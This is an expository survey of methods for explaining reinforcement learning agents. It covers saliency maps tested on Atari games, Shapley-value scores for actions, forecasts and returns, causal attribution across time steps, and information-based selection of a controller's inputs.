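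The third test examined the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. On the object map, distance and saliency correlated weakly and inconsistently over 1,000 recorded frames (−0.275 for one enemy, 0.119 for another). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations for all five were between −0.063 and 0.039.

The impression had some basis on the blur map. In the recorded frames, all five enemies were slightly more salient when close, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the enemies were moved, only one showed a clear correlation, and it was weak (−0.126). So here too, the logged correlations mostly disappeared under intervention. Like the tunnel test, this test corrects a human interpretation, but it does not show whether the agent needs to see enemies to survive, because it did not measure survival or reward.

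### Hiding the opponent in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a test that came much closer to measuring a whole-run effect. Importance maps of their Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible way to play. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

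The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation above 0.99. An agent can therefore copy the opponent's paddle position and largely ignore the ball. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this from the readable rules of a different type of agent, a decision tree, which compared the heights of the two paddles.

The maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important. The mistake was to assume that an agent whose map highlights the ball must be following the ball. The maps also couldn't show that the task doesn't require information about the opponent's paddle. Decision-tree agents trained without access to the opponent could play both versions of the game.

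Some of the collapse may be due to the unfamiliar sight of an invisible opponent. A variant called LazyEnemy keeps the opponent visible but freezes it after it returns the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance. They also simplified many other games, including one in which a chicken crosses a motorway, where they stopped all the cars. On 15 games, they compared agents with people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes. People did better on the altered version of 13 of the games. The most robust of the standard agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

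Blüml and colleagues conclude that only altering the game can expose such shortcuts. Their tests do catch failures that no saliency map would reveal. But a drop in points reflects both the loss of a cue and the agent's general difficulty in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't isolate the importance of one input.

The same question came up in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a map of the agent's value estimate gave more weight to the end wall than to the coin, but it couldn't show whether the coin mattered at all. *HackAtari* (2024) lists this agent and the Pong agents as cases that can be detected only by changing the game.

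### Maps for the chosen move

Other researchers tried to improve the maps. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that the blur and object methods highlight things that have nothing to do with the move the agent chose. In a chess position, removing a queen changes the value of every move, so the queen is salient even when the chosen move doesn't involve it. Their method, SARFA, turns the values of the moves into shares that add up to 1:

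$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

It records the drop Δp in the chosen move's share when a feature disappears. It also measures how much the shares of the other moves change relative to each other, using D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The saliency combines the two:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

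Suppose three moves have values 2, 1 and 0, and the agent chooses the first. If removing a feature lowers all three values by 1, the object map gives the feature a saliency of 1 and SARFA gives it 0. If removing the feature lowers the value of the chosen move alone by 1, the object map still gives 1, but SARFA gives 0.39.

Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to 40 players, who solved 57 per cent without a map, 72 per cent with SARFA maps, 41 per cent with blur maps and 25 per cent with object maps. Solving a chess puzzle means finding one good move, so this tests how well a map explains a single decision. SARFA ignores changes that affect all moves equally, which is appropriate for a whole run because such changes wouldn't alter what the agent does. But it still uses the network's estimates for only one position.

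Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that describes what the network learned should then change a great deal. The blur map changed surprisingly little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the choice of move. This happened because the blur method adds up changes over all the moves. When they counted only the chosen move, the problem largely disappeared.

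They also covered the whole screen and uncovered it a little at a time, starting with the most salient pixels. With a good map, the network's output should recover quickly. They measured this recovery separately for the estimated value of the state and the advantage of the chosen move. The table gives their averages over 1,000 screens of Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better. The occlusion map comes from sliding a black square over the screen.

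| Map | State value, black cover | State value, random cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, occlusion was best for the state value and SARFA for the advantage. With a cover of random pixels, both did worse than a random map. Changing the colour used to make the occlusion map raised its state-value result under the random cover to 2.98, but the new map did about as badly as a random map under the black cover. Results varied widely from screen to screen. Every test used single screens, so even a perfect result would not show that a map predicts the points an agent loses over a game.

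### Tests that link saliency to reward

In one recent study, saliency did predict the outcome of whole games. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency within each object and compared four learning algorithms on Breakout. In agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each move, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency. In agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, they received about 20 per cent. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. They measured

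$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

where r is the average reward over ten games. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr came close to −1, an almost total loss, while for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of them.

The comparison probably worked because missing the ball hurts each agent about equally. Ranking different objects by importance for one agent is harder, and Beylier and colleagues did not test whether hiding the ball would hurt a DQN agent more or less than recolouring the bricks.

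Another approach builds the reward into the method. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) looks for the parts of the image that preserve the agent's reward instead of those that reproduce each action. In a driving task that rewards keeping to the right of the lane, its method mostly highlighted the white line on the right, while a method that matched actions highlighted somewhat different details. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a faster way to estimate Shapley values for the return.

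In principle, one could also compute the missing part of the chain rule by taking gradients through the game itself. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console to allow this, and their version reproduces 64 games pixel for pixel. But in Space Invaders, the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon, because the cannon's position is a whole number of pixels and so has no slope. A smoothed calculation recovered the link between joystick and screen and put all of its weight on the cannon. Maier and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a trained agent.

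### What the maps are still good for

Saliency maps are useful for spotting an input that directly determines the next move. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert and added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move, much like the digit that de Haan and colleagues drew on the Pong screen. Control agents saw random values there. The two groups played alike, but the blur maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 35 per cent picked the control agent as the more robust, and 58 per cent did when the maps were added.

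Researchers can also use maps to decide what to test next, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using them. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and their maps showed almost no response to the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues therefore checked the rewards and found no direct penalty for getting caught. They suspected this gave the agents too little reason to learn to avoid ghosts. Adding a penalty and retraining the agents would test that explanation.

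## Grid worlds and road signs: Shapley values for actions, forecasts and returns

An Atari game has too many states for anyone to calculate exactly how much worse an agent would do if an object were missing, but in a world with a handful of states this can be done by hand. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, used such small worlds to show that an input can have one Shapley value for the agent's action, another for its forecast of the return and a third for the return it obtains. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues extended this work into a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which treats *behaviour*, *predictions* and *outcomes* as separate targets.

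### A value for every set of known inputs

The Shapley formula needs a number v(C) for every set C of known inputs. This v is called the *characteristic function*, and SVERL has one for each target. For behaviour, it is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when it can read only the inputs in C:

$$v_{\text{act}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

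S ranges over the states that the policy π visits, weighted by how often it visits them, and the condition keeps only the states that match s on the inputs in C. So the agent does what it would do on average across the states it cannot tell apart. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule using only C approximates the full policy's action probabilities with a lower mean squared error.

For predictions, the average is over the forecast V̂ instead of the action:

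$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\hat V(S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Outcomes need an altered policy μ. It uses the probabilities v_act(C) whenever the agent is in state s, and it follows π everywhere else. The value is the return that this policy obtains from s:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

A log and the trained networks are enough to compute the first two functions. The third also depends on what happens after the altered actions, which may lead the agent to different states. Estimating it requires new runs, a model of the world, or stored experience that covers the states the altered policy reaches.

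### Forecasts that don't match the returns

The simplest example is a grid with two columns and three rows. The agent starts in either bottom square, loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 on reaching the top row. North is the best move in every square. Moving north each time gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row, and the agent spends equal time in the four squares below the top.

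Take the bottom-left square. With neither coordinate known, the forecast is the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9, which is 8.5. Knowing the row, y, lowers it to 8. Knowing the column, x, leaves it at 8.5, and knowing both gives 8. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_y = \tfrac12(8-8.5) + \tfrac12(8-8.5) = -0.5, \qquad \phi_x = \tfrac12(8.5-8.5) + \tfrac12(8-8) = 0$$

Hiding y doesn't change the return, because the agent moves north anyway. Both outcome scores are zero. An engineer who ranked the sensors by their forecast scores would keep the one for y, although this agent needs no sensors.

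In Tic-Tac-Toe, forecast scores miss inputs the agent needs. Beechey and colleagues use an opponent that never makes a mistake, so an optimal agent always draws, and a draw is worth 0. In one position, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent must block. The forecast is 0 whichever squares are known, so every square gets a forecast score of 0. The two squares with the opponent's marks get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

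The forecast and outcome scores can also have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code is AB and the agent has guessed AA. The reply that one letter is in the right place leaves two possible codes, AB and BA. This clue helps the agent choose its next guess and improves its return, so Beechey and colleagues find large positive scores for behaviour and outcome. The clue's forecast score is negative because a reply of "none" would have left only one code.

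Several earlier studies, including some on emergency control of power grids, applied Shapley values to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues object that this explains a forecast for an agent that has all its inputs. The resulting scores don't measure how the agent would act if an input were missing.

Forecast scores can still suggest what to do when the agent can change an input directly. Consider a game with two dice, where each die is an input. The agent may re-roll either or both, and it wins if the total is at least 10 when the game ends. At (3, 6), the forecast score is −0.22 for the 3 and 0.23 for the 6. In every state of this game, a die's score is negative exactly when the optimal policy re-rolls it.

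### Two junctions

A car drives to its destination by following road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. The sign at the first junction reads "right, 10 miles", and the one at the second reads "left, 2 miles". Each turn subtracts 1 from the return, and arriving adds 10. At the first junction, the car can turn either way and reach the destination by routes of equal length. At the second, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the run.

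The car visits each junction once per run, so without the sign it turns left or right with equal probability. The arrow or the distance alone is enough to identify the junction.

| Quantity | Both known | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Score of arrow | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: chance of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction: return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
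| First junction: return forecast | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: chance of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: return obtained | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second junction: return forecast | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 4 in the fifth row is the average of 9 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The arrow's outcome score there is ½(9 − 4) + ½(9 − 9) = 2.5, and the distance has the same score.

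The behaviour scores are identical at the two junctions, although the sign is worth nothing at the first and 5 points at the second. They measure how much the sign affects the turn, but they leave out the slope or advantage needed to convert a change in action into a change in return.

As with the copied input earlier, the distance gets credit here even if the car's software reads only the arrow. Drawing the missing arrow independently of the distance would give the arrow an outcome score of 5 at the second junction and the distance a score of 0. But the calculation would then include signs the car never encounters, such as "right, 2 miles".

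Scores can also cancel when averaged over a run. For turning right, the arrow's behaviour score is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, so its average is zero. Its forecast scores cancel too. Beechey and colleagues prove that this happens for every input and every policy if the average weights states by how often the policy visits them, because both kinds of score measure departures from an average over those same states. Outcome scores don't have to cancel, and here they average 1.25 for each feature.

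Behaviour and outcome scores can also rank two inputs differently. In one square of another grid, Beechey and colleagues found that x did more than y to make the best move likely, but the two contributed equally to the return. Knowing x also made the worst move more likely. On a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board with two mines, however, the two kinds of score agreed. In two successive positions, both were highest for the only square whose number could reveal exactly where the second mine was.

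Even exact scores are easy to over-interpret. The 2023 paper reported that, in one state of a simulated taxi, the y coordinate contributed more to the return than the x coordinate did. It attributed this to the risk of trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. Beechey and colleagues later found that they had swapped the two coordinates. The explanation sounded reasonable because it covered only some of the subsets that a Shapley value averages over.

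### A sensor that fails for the whole run

In the outcome score, the agent regains all its inputs as soon as it leaves the state being explained, but a broken sensor usually stays broken.

Suppose the car's sign reader fails at the first junction and stays off, and the other route has a similar second junction. The first turn still subtracts 1 from the return, but the second junction is now worth 4 instead of 9. The return falls from 8 to 3, although both features have an outcome score of zero at the first junction.

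The performance difference identity shows how to get from one calculation to the other. If the agent never returns to state s, the loss from hiding inputs there is

$$v_{\text{out}}(\mathcal F) - v_{\text{out}}(C) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\bigl[A_\pi(s,a)\bigr]$$

where 𝓕 is the full set of inputs and A_π is the advantage. Adding up these losses over the states that the impaired agent visits gives the whole-run loss. For the car, it is 0 + 5 = 5.

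As the cart example showed, an average over the intact agent's states can be badly wrong, even with a better substitute for the missing reading. If the cart's policy fills in that reading with its best guess from the other one, the average gives an added long-run cost of about 113 when velocity is missing and 50 when position is missing, a modest gap. But without velocity the cart's swings still grow by about 4 per cent every second, while without position the cart only drifts.

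Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, which hides the inputs in every state. Using this version can change both the size and the sign of a score. Their example is a grid with two columns and four rows, where a missing square blocks the way north from the bottom-left corner. The agent must go east from there and north from everywhere else. A move into a wall carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the agent where it was. The scores below are for the agent's two starting squares.

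| Start | Inputs hidden | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | In this square only | 4 | 2 |
| Bottom left | In every square | 4.5 | 2 |
| Bottom right | In this square only | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Bottom right | In every square | 0.5 | 0 |

In the bottom-right square, knowing only the row makes the agent more likely to try going east into the wall, so y has a negative score. Further up, knowing the row makes the agent more likely to go north, and over the whole run this gain exactly offsets the loss.

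Beechey and colleagues weight the global scores by how often the agent visits each square and report averages of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. With the layout and visiting frequencies in the 2025 paper, the averages are 0.86 and 0.36, a similar ratio.

The global version fixes the main fault by including the later steps, but it still doesn't measure the effect of a single failed sensor. In this grid, the agent can lose y for the whole run without lowering its return, because x alone identifies the right move. Losing x lowers the return by 1.5 points, averaged over the two starts. The Shapley value of y is still positive because, in half of the orders, x is hidden when y is revealed. To predict the damage from one failure, an engineer should use the single difference v(𝓕) − v(𝓕 without i), with the input hidden in every state.

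Both versions also assume that the agent recognises a missing reading and replaces it with an average from its normal experience. But a real sensor may get stuck at a false value, as in the greenhouse's false drought. An impaired agent can also reach states that have no match in the intact agent's experience, so there is nothing to average and someone must decide how to extend the rule for missing inputs.

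### The cost of exact scores, and a faster approximation

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets. For behaviour and predictions, each subset needs an average over the states the policy visits. For outcomes, each pair of a state and a subset needs its own estimate of the return under a different policy. Minesweeper on the small board has 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which means 65,536 subsets for each state and about 11.5 billion pairs. Testing each sensor's failure separately takes much less computation, since it needs only 16 impaired policies and the intact one. But unlike Shapley values, it gives two duplicate sensors a score of zero each.

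*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, replaces the large sums with trained neural networks. Its method, FastSVERL, trains one network to reproduce the policy's action probabilities when a special marker hides some inputs. States that differ only in their hidden inputs look identical to the network, so it gives them all the same output. The output that minimises its squared error is the average of the policy's action probabilities across those states, which is exactly v_act(C). A similar network handles forecasts.

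For outcomes, another network replaces the billions of separate estimates. It takes the current state, the state in which inputs are hidden, and the set of inputs that remain visible, and estimates the return. Its training data can come from new runs of the altered policies or from the original agent's stored experience. Using stored experience was faster in the tests, but it works only if that experience covers the states that the altered policies reach.

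The last network outputs the Shapley values themselves. Instead of summing over every subset, it uses the fact that Shapley values solve a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{C}\Bigl[v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Bigr]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\phi_i = v(\mathcal F) - v(\varnothing)$$

The training draws subsets at random, with probability

$$p(C) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

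At the second junction, for instance, the arrow alone and the distance alone each raise the return by 5, but the two scores must add up to 5, so the best compromise is 2.5 each. The network's scores don't automatically add up to the required total, so after training the method divides any shortfall equally among the inputs.

In a version of Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where exact values are available, the networks reached mean squared errors below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so the networks could still misrank two inputs with similar scores. Errors also accumulate, because the last network is trained on the estimates of the earlier ones.

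In grids of varying size, the number of updates needed to train the approximation grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of inputs. In Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest with at least 280 billion states, the two behaviour networks together needed about two million updates at each size. Nobody can compute exact values for games that large, so these results show that training converged but don't show whether the scores were correct.

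A shortcut removes the network that estimates v_act(C). Each training step randomly picks one visited state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's action probability there as a noisy target. The noise averages out over many steps. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the training time for behaviour scores and was as accurate as using exact values of v_act(C). It saved little time for outcome scores, because estimating the altered returns takes most of the computation.

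The outcome scores also have weaker guarantees. The paper proves that ideal training would recover exact behaviour and prediction scores, but it has no such proof for the network that estimates altered returns. That network speeds up the calculation, but it still estimates returns with inputs hidden in only one state, so the scores don't measure the effect of a sensor that stays broken.

### Following a change through earlier steps

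SVERL asks how much an agent depends on an input in a given state. Another question is how much an earlier reading or action affected a later decision. Wang and colleagues answer it with a causal model that links the variables within a step and from one step to the next. Each variable V_i depends on its direct causes, or parents, plus a disturbance:

$$V_i = f_i(\text{parents of } V_i) + U_i$$

The method starts from a causal diagram that someone supplies and learns the functions f_i from the agent's runs. For a particular run, it infers each disturbance U_i. It then changes one variable by a small amount δ, keeps the disturbances fixed, and recalculates everything downstream. To carry the change through later states and actions, it joins copies of the diagram end to end, one for each time step. Wang and colleagues call this a cascading model.

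The size of the indirect effects can be seen in a one-step example from their appendix. The action contains the terms x₁ − 2x₂², and x₂ = 2x₁ − 0.14, where −0.14 is the disturbance. At x₁ = 0.5, x₂ is 0.86. The ordinary gradient holds x₂ fixed and gives x₁ a score of 1. If x₂ is allowed to respond, the slope is

$$1 - 4\,x_2 \cdot 2 = 1 - 6.88 = -5.88$$

so the total effect is almost six times as large and in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues report only sizes, so their score would show the difference in size but not the change of sign.

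Their main multi-step test is Blackjack. The player sees the total of their hand, whether it holds an ace that can count as 11, and the dealer's visible card. They can draw another card or stick, which ends the game. The disturbance to the hand is the random choice of cards, so keeping it fixed means that the same cards arrive later.

A change of one point in the hand usually doesn't alter the decision to draw or stick. Scores based on the action were therefore zero for the hand at most steps, although the decision obviously depends on the hand. Wang and colleagues also use the change in the action value:

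$$w_i = \frac{\bigl|Q_\pi(s',a') - Q_\pi(s,a)\bigr|}{\delta}$$

where s′ and a′ are the state and action after the change. This score was usually above zero even when the action stayed the same.

They then measured how each earlier step affected the final decision of a longer game. The importance of the hand and of the dealer's card each stayed flat over time. An extra point in the first hand is still an extra point in the last one if the same cards follow, and the dealer's visible card doesn't change. A score computed from the final step alone would assign no importance to those early observations, because the policy no longer receives them.

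Earlier actions had less importance than later ones, which Wang and colleagues consider natural because distant actions should generally matter less. But sticking ends the game, so an early stick would have left no final decision to influence. The fitted model still produces a number for this case, which makes the result for actions less convincing than the flat lines for the cards.

In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad, the causal scores mostly resembled ordinary saliency scores, except for the craft's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground. While the craft was correcting its descent, the angle one step earlier generally mattered more than the current angle.

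These scores describe the effect of a change in the world, which is different from losing a sensor. One more point in the hand changes the player's prospects even if the player can't see it. Wang and colleagues give an example with two inputs, S₁ and S₂, each between −1 and 1, and the reward

$$R = 100\,S_2 + a\,S_1$$

The best action is a = 1 when S₁ is positive and a = −1 when it is negative. The Q score ranks S₂ first because of its large coefficient, while the action score correctly ranks S₁ first. If S₁ is equally likely to take any value in its range, hiding it lowers the average return by 0.5, while hiding S₂ does not lower it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the action score by default and the Q score as a supplement. In SVERL's terms, the Q score is closer to a forecast score than to an outcome score.

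The results also depend on the diagram and the fitted functions, and an error in either biases every later step. Wang and colleagues expect difficulties with images, which contain too many interacting variables. They also warn against comparing scores computed with different values of δ. In Blackjack, they changed the hand by one point but switched the ace on or off, so the relative sizes of those two scores partly reflect the units.

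## Choosing which measurements a controller should keep

Engineers usually choose a controller's inputs before they train it. Every extra measurement costs money or adds noise, and more inputs usually require more training data. The scores in the Atari and grid-world studies describe already-trained policies. Engineers choosing inputs instead need to know how much the best achievable return would drop without a given input, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task. They therefore look for conditions that guarantee a smaller set of inputs is enough, or they train policies on different sets and compare the returns.

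### Information and sufficiency

Many of these conditions use *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

H(X) is the entropy of X, its uncertainty in bits. A valve that is open half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A sensor that always reports correctly whether the valve is open shares 1 bit with it, a sensor that is right nine times in ten shares 0.53 bits, and a coin flip shares none. Researchers usually have to estimate these numbers from samples. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses distances between neighbouring data points.

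Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z), measures the information X and Y share once Z is known. It can be large even when I(X;Y) is zero. Suppose an agent earns a reward when its action matches a signal, and the action and signal are independent fair coin flips. The signal alone gives no information about the reward, but it gives a full bit once the action is known.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define what a reduced description of the state must preserve. The description, or *representation*, could be a subset of the sensors or a compressed camera image. It merges two states if it describes them identically. A representation is *π\*-sufficient* if the best policy takes the same action in any two states that it merges. It is *Q\*-sufficient* if every action also has the same long-run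 value in both:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

In the two-column grid where north is always the best move, an agent with no inputs can follow the best policy, so the empty set is π\*-sufficient. It isn't Q\*-sufficient, because going north is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The stricter condition matters for training because it ensures that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges to the best policy, although this may take a very long time. If a representation is only π\*-sufficient, the agent can still represent a best policy, but trial and error may never find it.

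*Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) describes the smallest sensor that could support a given policy. Such a sensor suits only that policy. If the policy reacts only to its current reading, the sensor groups states exactly by the action the policy takes in them. The car that accelerates at full power up to a fixed braking point would need a single bit, indicating whether it has passed that point.

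### What the remaining inputs must predict

Rewards are often rare, so researchers commonly train a representation to predict something more plentiful and hope that the representation keeps the information needed for control. Rakelly and colleagues compare three such objectives. Here, Z_t is the representation at time t and A_t is the action.

| What the representation must help to predict | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient for the best policy? |
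|---|---|---|
| The next state, given the action | I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) | Yes, if the reward depends only on the state |
| A later state, without the action | I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t) | Not always |
| The action, from the states before and after it | I(A_t; Z_{t+k} given Z_t) | Not always, even with the immediate reward added |

The positive result holds because, when rewards depend only on the state, the present provides information about future rewards only through future states. A representation that maximises the top quantity predicts those states, given the action, as well as the full state does, so it also predicts the return equally well. Any two states it merges therefore have the same expected return for every action, which makes the representation Q\*-sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state.

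The proof assumes data in which every state occurs and every action has a nonzero probability in each state. The cooling plant's old logs didn't meet that condition because fixed rules chose the actions. The restriction on rewards also matters. If a lamp changes colour at random every second and an agent earns a point for naming the current colour, the representation may discard the colour because it doesn't help predict the next state. The agent can then only guess.

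Rakelly and colleagues give a counterexample for the objective that leaves out the action, using four states, A to D. The agent's two moves lead to B and C from either A or D, and to A and D from either B or C. Only C has a reward, and the agent reaches it by going left from A but right from D. If the recorded agent moved at random, A and D give the same forecast, an even chance of B or C.

Merging A and D therefore leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, because the entropy of the next room falls from 2 bits to 1.5 and the uncertainty that remains once the present room is known also falls by half a bit, from 1 to 0.5. When the measure includes the action, merging lowers the information from 2 bits to 1. A planner that can't distinguish A from D assigns both moves an even chance of reaching the reward, and it can't aim for A. It earned a return of 0.5, half the optimal return of 1.0.

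A different counterexample shows that measurements sufficient for identifying the action can still be insufficient for control. Two halls each have a left and a right door. The left door leads to a reward in one hall, and the right door does in the other. All four rooms behind the doors look different, so the room where the agent ends up reveals which door it took, even if the hall is unknown. Merging the halls therefore loses no information about the action, or about the immediate reward if both halls have the same one. But the agent no longer knows which door to choose, so its return again falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

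### Catching fruit from images

Rakelly and colleagues tested these predictions on a simple video game in which an agent moves a paddle to catch a falling piece of fruit. They recorded 50,000 random steps. For each objective, they used these steps to train an image encoder, a network that compresses the screen. They then froze the encoders and trained agents on their output.

An encoder trained to identify the agent's action can ignore the fruit, which the agent doesn't control. Agents that used this encoder learned more slowly and reached lower returns, and a separate network made large errors when estimating the fruit's position from the encoding. A self-driving car with a similar representation might ignore the colour of a traffic light.

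In a variant of the game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its present position doesn't help predict the next one unless the action is known. When the encoder was trained to predict the next state without the action, attempts to recover the gripper's position did about as well as chance, so the agent could move under the fruit but had to open or close the gripper at random. The encoder trained with the action did at least as well as training directly on the reward in both games.

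The differences grew when ten randomly placed coloured circles replaced the plain background at every step. Agents trained directly on these images also did poorly, so a good representation helped more there.

Rakelly and colleagues also trained networks to copy nearly optimal action values from each encoding. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient encodings, yet policies based on the insufficient ones played worse. Rakelly and colleagues suspect that small errors in a few states substantially changed the agents' behaviour. If so, average prediction error is a poor guide to which inputs to keep, just as it was for the driving policies.

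The objective that includes the action can keep far too much, because it has to preserve everything predictable, including what doesn't affect the reward. The encoder trained with this objective still worked when the circles bounced around the screen predictably, but Rakelly and colleagues expect that a complicated enough background could use up its capacity.

Engineers apply a similar criterion to ordinary measurements. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses expert knowledge to remove redundant variables while keeping what predicts the next state, and adds two variables when a second aircraft must be avoided. Wang, Ponciroli and Vilim (2025), in *From Features to States*, automate the choice for an energy plant with thousands of candidate variables. Their method repeatedly fits a model and discards the least useful inputs,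 and an extra step keeps one part of the plant from dominating the selection. About ten variables were enough to match the prediction error of a much slower search. They judged the selection by how well it predicted the plant's behavior, so the result doesn't show how well a controller would perform with them.

### Working backwards from the reward

A designer who knows the reward can discard predictable variables that don't affect it. However, scoring each input against the immediate reward misses delayed effects. For example, the current setting of a railway switch determines which track a train will be on a minute later. If only the track affects the reward, that setting shares no information with the current reward, but it does share information with the return.

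*New Feature Selection Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Hachiya and Sugiyama, 2010) scores states by their conditional mutual information with the sequence of returns, which it estimates with a least-squares method. It tests the selection on simulated robot navigation. *Goal-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisi, Ramstedt and Peters) also uses returns, but to weight the construction of a few combined features while the controller learns.

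Scoring inputs against the return still favours those that predict it, even if they don't help to choose an action, as with S₂ in the earlier example with reward 100S₂ + aS₁. The return also depends on the policy that produced the data, so a sensor that a careful driver would use may show no benefit in a careless driver's log.

Castelletti, Galelli and colleagues (2011), in *Tree-based Variable Selection for Dimensionality Reduction of Large-scale Control Systems*, trace the delayed effects one link at a time. They first find the variables that explain the reward, then those that explain the next values of these variables, and repeat until they find no new ones.

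Their example is a robot on a square floor, with position (x, y) and heading h. It chooses a step length d and a steering angle s:

$$x' = x + d\cos h, \qquad y' = y + d\sin h, \qquad h' = h + s$$

(The walls stop it at the edges.) The robot loses a point on every step until x exceeds 0.8.

| To be explained | Variables that explain it | New variables |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | x, h, d | x, h, d |
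| Next x | x, h, d | None |
| Next h | h, s | s |

Steering has no effect on the immediate reward, so a one-step score would discard it and the robot could never turn towards its goal. The recursion selects steering through its effect on the heading. It never selects y, so the designer can leave out that sensor. The forward-prediction objective would keep y because y is predictable. Zhou applies the same distinction to learning from recorded data in *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning*: predicting the full state requires every variable, but the best policy can ignore those whose changes never affect the reward.

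For the cart on the rail, the cost depends on position, and the next position depends on position and velocity, so the recursion keeps both sensors. It doesn't rank them, and it can't show that losing the velocity sensor makes this controller unstable.

### A balancing robot and a reservoir

We rarely have exact equations for real systems, so Castelletti and colleagues fit a large set of regression trees to recorded steps and score each input by how much it reduces the variance of the quantity they want to explain. They add the highest-scoring input, fit a model, and score all the inputs again on the model's remaining errors, which keeps out redundant inputs. They repeat this until the fit no longer improves much.

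This is an ordinary one-step importance score. Applying it to every link in the chain can detect delayed effects, but the stopping rule can still remove an input whose effect is small at each step but large in total. For example, evaporation might explain too little of the daily change in a reservoir's level to pass the threshold, but still matter over a dry season.

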